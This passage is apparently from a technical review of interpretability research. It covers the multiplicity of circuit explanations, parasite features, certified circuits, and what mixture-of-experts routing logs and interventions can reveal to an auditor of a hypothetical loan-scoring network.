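The other search started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where its variables might be. It tested only two of the 56 possible algorithms and required every swap to match. Both passed, with 159 different placements in total.

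Some of these explanations may differ only in minor ways. For example, two of the 85 might differ only by a connection that has no effect, because Méloux and colleagues did not require a circuit to be minimal. But many of the explanations are incompatible, because they name different intermediate steps or put the same step in different neurons.

As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly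 further.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. If any circuit works in the earlier layers, the whole network has at least that many.

Evidence from language models is less complete but suggests the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters suggesting that several circuits can fit the same behaviour. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from Simba to the villain Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was asked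 only about the first step. In most riddles, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. Among the riddles where the full group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. A researcher who had found only one of those subsets might have reported it as the mechanism. Such alternative subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results.

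### Ways to choose between explanations

The usual response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The map for the two-neuron adding network was linear. A linear map cannot act as a lookup table, and there is some reason to think that networks store information linearly, since later layers can then read it easily. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of no case where a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear storage in small networks. The Pythia results also favour linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the name task, the swap accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly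 from the start.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $v$ and $g$. The model writes "are" if $v$ is positive and "is" if $v$ is negative. $g$ is −2 if the subject is a man and 2 if the subject is a woman, but nothing later in the network reads it. The hidden state is (−1, −2) for "The man next to the counter" and (−1, 2) for "The woman next to the counter", and the model continues both with "is".

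Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives two new ones, $(v+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-g)/\sqrt{2}$. Copying the first from the woman's sentence into the man's changes the hidden state to (1, 0), and the model writes "are". The rotation has joined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output, so the subject's gender misleadingly appears to determine whether the verb is plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and proved that linear maps can produce one whenever two such directions exist and the hidden states are well enough separated. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

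They also found a case that could easily have convinced a researcher. The 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99% of the time. A natural hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. Pure rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. In 27 + 64 = 91, swapping in "no carry" from another sum changed the answer to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet removing the two dimensions the map used reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly needs those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

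A second approach is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. A linear map that reaches 95% seems better evidence than an eight-layer network that reaches 100%, particularly if the eight-layer network also reaches 100% on a model with random weights. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and did not settle it. Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation.

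Testing an explanation on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the swap accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training data, though, because the same maps did well on unseen examples that resembled it.

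Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that a good explanation of a network should predict what happens in new situations. They accept that a network "implements" any algorithm for which some map exists, however contrived, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by judging each pair "same" or "different", the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. An algorithm that depends on a contrived map gives no reason to expect such generalisation. The reply is persuasive for scientific purposes, but an auditor must still decide which new situations to test.

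The last option is to accept that several descriptions can be true at once. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different quantities but make identical predictions, and Méloux and colleagues point out that the same might be true of explanations of networks. Whether this is acceptable in an audit depends on the claim being checked. If every explanation that fits a loan network implies that the applicant's area cannot change the score by more than a point, the auditor does not need to know which one is right. But if one explanation includes an estimate of the area that affects scores and another does not, the auditor cannot pass the network based on the second alone.

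### Explanations with guarantees

Some researchers have responded by asking for mathematical guarantees, which are harder to obtain than a high score on a sample of swaps. These guarantees cover different properties, and none proves that an explanation is the only one that fits the network.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find circuits with guaranteed stability when the examples used in the search change. Methods that search for circuits need a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few photographs can produce a different circuit. To prevent this, Anani and colleagues repeatedly delete a random selection of the examples and run the search on the rest. Each run counts as a vote for or against each component. A component enters the certified circuit only if its share of votes in favor exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If its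 share of votes against exceeds $\tau$, they certify that it is not part of the circuit. Otherwise they make no decision.

Suppose each run deletes every example with probability $p$, and somebody changes $r$ of the examples. In a proportion $p^r$ of the runs, all the changed examples get deleted, so the change makes no difference. A component's share of the votes can therefore move by at most $1 - p^r$. A majority for the component survives as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, which gives the largest number of changes that the guarantee covers:

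$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the guarantee covers any five additions, removals or replacements. If each run deletes only half of the examples, it covers no changes. Because researchers estimate the votes from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds at a stated confidence level.

Anani and colleagues applied the method to standard image classifiers and to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images. But the guarantee covers only how the search responds to changes in the examples, so a different search method could produce another circuit that is just as stable.

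*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits that provably agree with the full model across a continuous range of inputs, such as all small changes to an image, or across a range of values for the parts outside the circuit. The algorithms can also guarantee that a circuit is minimal in various senses. The experiments cover only image models.

The strictest approach uses an explanation to prove how well a network performs, as Wu and colleagues did for the reordering networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this approach on transformers whose task was to pick the largest of several numbers, and which had one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. An explanation shortens the proof when it shows that the network handles many inputs in the same way.

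According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), such proofs assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, so complexity counts against it. A map that worked as a lookup table would have no advantage, because a proof that had to go through the table entry by entry would be no shorter than one that checked every input. Two different explanations could still both lead to short proofs with strong guarantees.

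The main obstacle is the size of the network. No explanation matches a trained network exactly, so the proof has to assume the worst about each small mismatch. In a network with many layers, these worst-case errors accumulate until the guarantee is worthless. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, which would be easier to obtain but would not be proofs.

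### What declared modules rule out

An architecture with named parts might reduce the number of explanations in advance. Suppose an adding network is divided into two modules. Module A receives $x$ and $y$, module B receives $z$, and a final step adds their outputs. In the network without modules, all three orders of addition passed the swap test. Here an auditor can require each variable to belong to a single module. That excludes the hypothesis that the network adds $y$ and $z$ first, because $y$ is in A and $z$ is in B. It also excludes the hypothesis that the network adds $x$ and $z$ first, for the same reason.

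Swapping module A's entire output does not establish what A does. A might add $x$ and $y$ and output the sum, or it might output both numbers unchanged, in which case the final step does all the adding. The swap has the same effect either way, so both hypotheses pass on all million pairs.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved which recodings of a representation preserve every explanation built on its blocks, assuming that the blocks are fixed and each stands for one concept. One can recode the contents of each block in any reversible way and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of where each block's coordinates have gone. Any recoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one explanation. For example, if two blocks hold one bit each and the first bit is replaced with the XOR of both, then setting the first concept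 to 0 requires knowing the second. An auditor can therefore intervene on whole blocks with some confidence, but the individual numbers inside a block have no fixed meaning. The theorem assumes that blocks match concepts, so it cannot show that a designer's label for a block is correct.

The experts in an MoE layer separate computation less than these blocks do. Their outputs are separate only until the layer adds them to the hidden state, and later layers receive the total. The maps in the theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues act on the whole hidden state, so routing doesn't rule them out. An auditor could require maps that stay within one expert's output, but in Kimi K3 that output is a vector of 7,168 numbers, which is large enough for a flexible map to find almost any variable in it.

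Named parts make the search for circuits easier. For one token in one layer of Kimi K3, 18 experts run, including the shared ones, and a well-funded auditor could test all 262,144 subsets of them one by one, as Yavuz did with groups of 12 neurons. Across all 92 MoE layers, though, the number of subsets exceeds $10^{498}$. Méloux and colleagues studied only ordinary networks without modules, so their counts do not indicate how many explanations would remain in a modular one.

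Looking inside a module may not settle its meaning either. If module A outputs $x$ and $y$, one can recode this pair as $x + y$ and $x - y$ without losing information, and the final step then uses only $x + y$. One auditor could accurately report that A passes on two separate numbers, and another that A supplies their sum.

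## What recorded expert choices show

Many researchers study MoE models only by observing the routing. They run a model on a large body of text and record which experts run for each token at each layer, often with those experts' routing weights or the router's scores for every expert. They then compare this record with, for example, the subject of the text or the kind of reasoning step the model is writing. These comparisons take little compute and can cover millions of tokens, but they show only correlations. An expert may run mostly on legal text even if the model could handle legal text just as well without it.

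### Experts and subjects

In early 2024, Mistral AI tested whether the experts in its model Mixtral specialised by subject. It used the Pile, a collection of texts sorted by source, and counted how many of each expert's tokens came from each source. It found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (quoted in Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*). Routing seemed to follow syntax more closely than subject. However, other developers, including DeepSeek, reported that texts from different fields use markedly different experts.

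Lasy and colleagues repeated Mistral's test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and runs four of them per token. They took about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. For each expert $E$ and source $u$ they computed

$$\frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)},$$

which is the share of the expert's tokens that come from the source, divided by the source's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means no preference. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Most were in fact close to 1, although some individual experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers. The sources are only a rough stand-in for subjects, so this test could miss experts whose subject cuts across several sources.

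### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for both sets of reports. Because the router is linear, it gives similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states, whatever the reason for the similarity. Their Proposition 1 makes this precise. Let $P$ be the router's matrix, let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the hidden states of two tokens, and let $\Pi_r$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states in a sample. Then

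$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \;\le\; \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| \;+\; \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' router scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a distance. The second term covers the other directions and is usually small. The inequality follows from splitting $h_i - h_j$ into its part along the main directions and the rest, applying $P$ to each, and using the triangle inequality.

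On this account, an expert that runs mostly on chemistry does so because chemistry tokens have similar hidden states when they reach the router. Explaining the router's choices would require explaining why those hidden states are similar, which nobody can yet do in general. Wang and colleagues therefore consider expert specialisation at least as hard to understand as the hidden states.

The inequality implies that similar hidden states produce similar scores, but not the converse. In the five models that Wang and colleagues examined, pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with very different hidden states. In their abstract, they call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the proposition and the measurements support only sufficiency. Similar scores do not guarantee identical choices either,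 because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied experts.

Training can also keep information out of the routing log. In some models, the hidden states in deep layers share a large component. If the router gave this component more weight for some experts than for others, those experts would receive too many tokens. Wang and colleagues proved that training with a simplified penalty on uneven expert use pushes the router to weight the shared component equally for every expert, so it does not affect the choice. They observed this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, whose training included a penalty on uneven use, but not in two models that balance their experts in other ways.

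They then tried to predict expert use from a text's content, with poor results. They ran solutions by 60 language models to 30 questions from a mathematics competition through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of expert use, and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, and solutions to different questions by the same model overlapped by about as much. Expert use therefore depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which question it answered. Repeated solutions by one model to one question overlapped considerably more.

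Routing on a prompt is also a poor guide to routing on the answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. The two patterns diverged once the model began answering the exam question, a difference that an auditor who recorded routing only on the prompts would have missed.

### Twenty features of one expert

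Lasy and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how experts specialise. One is that an expert handles a coherent domain, such as medicine, made up of related topics like anatomy and disease. The other, which they suspected was right and call superposed specialisation, is that an expert handles a collection of narrow topics with little in common.

To tell them apart, they used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features, then estimated how much each feature helps an expert get selected. An expert runs if its score exceeds a threshold set by the scores of competing experts. Without removing the feature, they used the slope of the router's scores to estimate how much the expert's lead over that threshold would shrink if the feature were absent. For each expert, they kept the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens it received from those it did not. A language model described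 every feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they would fall into about

$$50\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The experts in one late layer of gpt-oss-20b averaged 11.3, and those in the last layer of OLMoE, a smaller open model, averaged 10.8. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

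One cluster per expert is a strict standard, since a medical expert's features could easily fall into separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. Even so, 11 is much closer to chance than to 1, and C and spices have no obvious common subject. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. First, topics that seldom occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, if each training batch covers only a few subjects, the penalty for using experts unevenly spreads every subject over many experts.

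They also tested whether a written explanation of an expert could predict when it runs. A language model wrote the explanation from examples grouped by feature, and a second model used it to judge new passages. They scored the judgements with F1, which combines precision $p$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall $r$ (the share of true cases that receive a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

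The average score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. A method that only looked up which words each expert usually receives scored 0.30 and 0.34. With the best settings for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64, so more than half of the "yes" answers were wrong and the explanations missed about a third of the true cases.

### The case for readable experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee reach a more optimistic conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They first trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, allowing each probe to use only a few neurons, sometimes just one. Across 12 models, a single neuron inside an expert usually identified a concept better than a single neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer, and the advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts.

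This comparison may favour MoE models. Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the whole model for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts, whereas an ordinary model has one feed-forward network per layer. A larger pool gives more chances to find one unusually clear neuron. The probes also used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so the router had already done part of the sorting, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge.

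They then analyzed whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages where its weighted output was largest and had a language model describe in a sentence what the expert did. A second model was given the description and 20 new passages, half of which came from the expert, and judged which passages fit the description. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the sparsest routing, many exceeded 0.9.

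The descriptions suggested narrow tasks more often than broad subjects. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE runs inside mathematical formatting code and raises the scores of closing brackets. Another, in an early layer, favours the vocabulary of patents. To check such patterns numerically, Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's preferred output words differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was largest with the finest clusters, and they take this as evidence of narrow tasks. But part of this result comes from the measure itself, because merging clusters can never increase this kind of score. Finer clusters will therefore tend to give higher scores even for an expert with a broad subject.

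The descriptions also correctly predicted what experts would do on new sentences. For instance, one expert should run on "the" in "the elephant in the room" and raise the score for "room". Herbst and colleagues tested 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the tested expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time. The researchers call this causal evidence, but they calculated each expert's direct contribution to the word's score without removing the expert, so the test does not show what the model would have done without it.

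These results look incompatible with those of Lasy and colleagues, but the two groups scored their explanations in different ways.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that count as the expert's | Those where it contributes most | Any in which the router selects it |
| Share of such passages in the test | 50% | 15% |
| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
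| What counts as a match | A rough fit with the description | A specific pattern in context |
| F1 of the explanations | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.49 and 0.60 on average |

Lasy and colleagues also ran the other group's method on their own test. The method averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where it did worse than the word lookup. Its descriptions of 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero. The simplest explanation is that an expert can have a recognisable function where it contributes most and a mixture of other functions elsewhere. A routing log records every selection, including the many in which the expert contributes little, so the lower scores better indicate what an auditor can infer from a log entry.

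A later study suggests why subjects can show up in routing even though experts are mixed. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside experts by their contribution to the layer's output, taking the expert's weight into account. They tested six models on nine groups of texts, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Of the top 6.25% of neurons, two samples from the same group shared 58–74%, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

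Each subject's neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held most of the neurons important for that subject alone. On new text, the router sent these experts 4 to 26 percentage points more of the subject's traffic than of other subjects' traffic. Some of this agreement is circular, because an expert that runs more often has more chances to accumulate highly ranked neurons. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for that, the typical correlation between an expert's neurons and its traffic fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but remained positive in every model. A log of expert choices would reflect these preferences only faintly, because it does not record which neurons inside an expert were active.

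### What the router can and cannot read

If single experts are ambiguous, the sequence of experts chosen across layers might be clearer. Five experts that each handle ten unrelated topics may have only one topic in common. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) pursue this idea in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, starting with an exact account of what determines each choice of expert.

They rely on the router being a single linear map, which *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes as the standard design in current open-weight models. If $R$ is the router's matrix and $h$ is the hidden state it receives, the scores are $Rh$, so any component of $h$ that is perpendicular to every row of $R$ doesn't affect the scores.

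One can isolate that part with a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as $R = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the rows of $R$. Projecting $h$ onto them gives the part that the router can read, and subtracting this from $h$ gives the part it cannot:

$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - VV^\top h.$$

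Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

$$R\,h^{\text{blind}} = U\Sigma V^\top h - U\Sigma V^\top V V^\top h = U\Sigma V^\top h - U\Sigma V^\top h = 0.$$

The split is exact and requires no training. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state has 2,048 numbers and each layer has 128 experts, so the visible part has at most 128 dimensions and the blind part has at least 1,920. The selected experts receive both parts.

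In six models, Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part to predict the token's highest-scoring expert. Probes on the visible part predicted the expert at the same layer about 99% of the time, as expected. Probes on the blind part did so about 67% of the time, although that part cannot have influenced the choice.

This happens because both parts come from the same token in the same context. Suppose a router reads only whether a word is a noun, and the blind part records whether the previous word was "the". Nouns often follow "the", so the previous word predicts the expert fairly well. But changing that record just before the router runs would not change which experts it selects. A probe cannot distinguish this case from one where the router uses the information. The same limit applies to every correlation between experts and subjects, however strong.

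It also weakens one of Ye and colleagues' conclusions. The blind part predicts the expert at the next layer 65–75% of the time, and the visible part only about 35%. Ye and colleagues infer that experts transform the blind part into the signal for the next router. That may be true, but the probe results also fit another explanation. The next router has a different matrix, so it could be reading directions that were already in the hidden state but that the current router doesn't read.

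### Tokens that share a path

The two parts hold different kinds of information. In all six models, the blind part held most of the information about the text's language and the token's identity and position, especially in the middle layers. If routers in those layers make little use of such surface details, tokens that take the same path through them should have something else in common.

Ye and colleagues tested this on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. They recorded each token's highest-scoring expert at nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that matched at all nine. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald's. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they followed 500 colons through all 48 layers.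 Colons in Python type declarations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different routes, although the token was identical.

To find out where this grouping comes from, they sorted hidden states into 32 clusters per layer, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector, and then grouped tokens that had the same sequence of clusters. At least 95% of the groups made sense to an automated judge whichever vector they used. Ten tokens sampled from one group included on average 4.3 different tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the whole vector and 1.1 for the blind part. The blind groups mostly repeated one word, while the visible groups contained different words with a similar role.

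This is good evidence that paths carry more meaning than single experts, but weaker evidence that every path has one meaning, which is what the paper's title suggests. Nine layers of 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so even among 10 million tokens, many will probably have a path to themselves, and a path with only one token can't be tested for coherence. The paths also leave out the other three experts that run at each layer.

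### Reading reasoning steps from the router

Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, asked whether routing reveals what kind of step a model is taking. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems and divided its reasoning into 78,955 short segments. A language model, GPT-5.5, gave each segment one of six labels:

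- planning, which proposes how to proceed
- execution, which derives a new result
- restatement, which repeats something already established
- fact, which brings in outside knowledge such as a theorem
- reflection, which checks or revises earlier work
- conclusion, which states a result or closes a step

Some linear probes were trained to predict the label from the router's 128 scores at one or more layers, and others from the hidden state. The results are F1 scores averaged over the six labels, on problems held out from training. Always guessing the most common label scores 0.096.

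| What the probe receives | Numbers | Single tokens | Whole segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router scores, one layer | 128 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| Router scores, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 | 0.731 |
| Hidden state, one layer | 2,048 | 0.658 | 0.743 |
| Hidden states, nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 | 0.736 |

Nine layers of router scores thus did about as well as the hidden state, using roughly half as many numbers. These scores cover the experts that were not selected, so they contain more information than a record of which experts were chosen. A probe given only the choices from four layers scored 0.701 on segments from the dataset it had trained on and 0.561 on segments from other subject areas.

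A probe might score well just by detecting phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". Wang, Fayyaz and Peng ran two controls to test this. The first compared probes given the same neighbouring context. The probe using router scores reached 0.709, compared with 0.624 for the model's initial word vectors, 0.566 for word frequencies and 0.124 for the segment's position in the text. The second control removed the first five tokens of each segment, where such phrases usually occur. The probe's result fell only from 0.693 to 0.677, while a probe using only those five tokens reached 0.626.

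The controls rule out the crudest shortcuts, but wording still accounts for much of the result. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text contains everything that determines a label, and a better text-based predictor might close the gap. The study doesn't report checking the labels against human judgement.

The link between experts and steps also appeared in other subjects. The researchers chose the ten experts most associated with a type of step in one dataset and used them to rank segments in another. The datasets covered mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. The average score at one late layer was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reflection transferred best, at 0.86, and execution had one of the weaker scores, at 0.63.

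Wang, Fayyaz and Peng then changed the routing to stop models from repeatedly checking a correct answer. They lowered the scores of chosen experts so that the router would not select them. Across four models and four sets of problems, this reduced the number of tokens by a median of 30.4% and by as much as 63.3%. Accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing equally large random sets of experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases, so the reduction depended on which experts were suppressed.

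On 100 problems, suppressing 200 planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the output 22% shorter, while suppressing reflection experts made it 5% longer and suppressing execution experts made it 52% longer. The researchers found that although repeated checking looks like too much reflection, each new round begins with a plan, such as trying another method. They took 314 points in the reasoning of a related model, Qwen3.6, where it had already answered and was about to start a new stage, and let it continue from each point with and without the planning experts. Without suppression, 23 of the next plans opened a new line of checking and 23 wrapped up, compared with 11 and 68 with suppression.

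The routing record had correctly identified experts that ran during reflection, but it did not predict what would happen without them. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng acknowledge that such associations do not establish what an expert controls.

### The same path with opposite results

A network can send two applicants through the same experts and still treat them differently, as a small version of the loan network shows. Suppose its hidden state has three numbers. The first summarises the applicant's finances, the second is 1 for applicants from one town and −1 for those from another, and the third, which starts at 0, is an adjustment to the credit score. The layer has four experts and runs two of them. Its router multiplies the first number by 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 to get the four experts' scores and does not use the other two numbers.

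Applicants A and B have the same finances but live in different towns, so their hidden states are (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Both get the router scores 2, 1, −1 and −2, so both go to experts 1 and 2, with weights 0.696 and 0.256.

Expert 2 outputs (1, 0, 0) for both applicants. Expert 1 has two neurons, one for each town, and together they output three times the second number into the third position:

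$$F_1(h) = \big(0,\; 0,\; 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2)\big).$$

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state before the layer | (2, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Visible part | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Blind part | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Experts and weights | 1 (0.696), 2 (0.256) | 1 (0.696), 2 (0.256) |
| Output of expert 1 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, −3) |
| Hidden state after the layer | (2.26, 1, 2.09) | (2.26, −1, −2.09) |

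If the final score is 600 plus ten times the third number, A gets 621 and B gets 579. The lender approves A and rejects B because of where they live. Recording the router's full scores would not reveal this, because they are also identical for both applicants. Nor would recording the choices in further layers, if their routers also read only the first number and their experts changed it equally for both applicants. An auditor could find the problem by switching B's second number to 1 and rerunning the layer.

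The example is artificial, but in real networks, too, the router's choices do not depend on most directions in the hidden state, while the experts receive all of them. A routing log cannot show whether a particular network uses the directions that don't affect routing unfairly.

Different routes can also produce the same layer output. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes two routes that differ in only one expert, where the two differing experts have equal weights and produce the same output for the token.

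### How much a path can hold

A simple count shows how much a path must leave out. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, give a formula for the most information that a token's expert choices can carry. If a model chooses $k$ of $n$ experts at each of $L$ layers, the limit is $L\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 of 128 experts at 48 layers, so its limit is

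$$48 \times \log_2\binom{128}{8} \approx 48 \times 40.4 \approx 1{,}938 \text{ bits}.$$

The hidden state at one layer has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. The whole path is at most 6% of that size. At any one layer, the choice of experts is at most 40.4 bits, or about 0.12% of the hidden state. Recording the eight weights as well, at 16 bits each, raises this to about 0.5%.

Both figures are inexact measures of meaningful information, because many of the bits in a hidden state may be redundant and routers do not use all combinations of experts equally often. For gpt-oss-20b, the formula gives a limit of 363 bits per token, while the choices that Nuriyev and Kulp recorded contained at most 206 bits.

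Even so, a path holds enough information to reveal a great deal about the input. Identifying one token in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a separate network to reconstruct short passages from expert choices alone, and it recovered 91% of the tokens. This is consistent with the finding that middle routers make little use of a token's identity, because the reconstruction used all 24 layers, and Ye and colleagues found that the first and last routers have access to that identity.

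This reconstruction gives no new information to an auditor who already has the text. The loan auditor could recover every shop name from the routing log and still not know whether the shops had changed the score. But the reconstruction affects who can see the logs, because Nuriyev and Kulp advise developers to protect expert choices as carefully as the text itself. A lender could reasonably refuse to release routing logs for the same reason it would refuse to release its customers' card transactions.

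## What changes when the route is changed

A network can treat two applicants differently even when their routing logs are identical, so an auditor has to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes. Researchers who do this with MoE models mostly use four experimental designs.

| Design | What the researcher does | What the result can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | Raises an expert's router score until the router selects it | Can this expert push the output in some direction? |
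| Removal | Deletes a selected expert's output | Does the output change without this expert? |
| Swapping | Replaces a selected expert with an idle one | Does it matter that this expert ran and not the other? |
| Restoration | Corrupts the input, then puts back one expert's original contribution | How much of the lost answer does this contribution recover? |

Forcing the route through an expert shows what the expert can do, which may differ from what it normally does. An expert might be able to make a model more likely to write digits even if the model usually produces them by other means. Removing the expert comes closer to testing whether the model relies on it, but backup pathways can hide its role.

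Small choices within a design also matter. If eight experts each have a weight of 0.125 and a researcher removes one, the researcher can leave the other seven weights unchanged or divide the missing 0.125 among them. The second option strengthens seven experts as well as removing one.

### When later layers respond

Changing a layer alters the hidden state that later routers receive, so they may select different experts. A researcher can allow this or fix the routers' choices to those from the original run.

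Suppose the loan network would give an applicant 605 points, except that expert A in an early layer subtracts 10 because of the applicant's town. A also writes a marker into the hidden state. If the marker is present, a later router selects expert B, which doesn't change the score. Otherwise, the router selects expert C, which subtracts 10 for the same town.

| What the auditor does | Later expert | Score |
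|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 595 |
| Removes A and lets the later router respond | C | 595 |
| Removes A and holds the later choice at B | B | 605 |
| Removes C | B | 595 |
| Removes A and C | B | 605 |

Letting the router respond shows what the network would do without A, and holding its choice fixed shows how much A contributed to the score of 595. Both results are correct, but an auditor who ran only the free-routing test would wrongly clear A. The last two rows add another problem, because removing A or C alone changes nothing when routing is free, but removing both raises the score by 10 points and turns a rejection into an approval.

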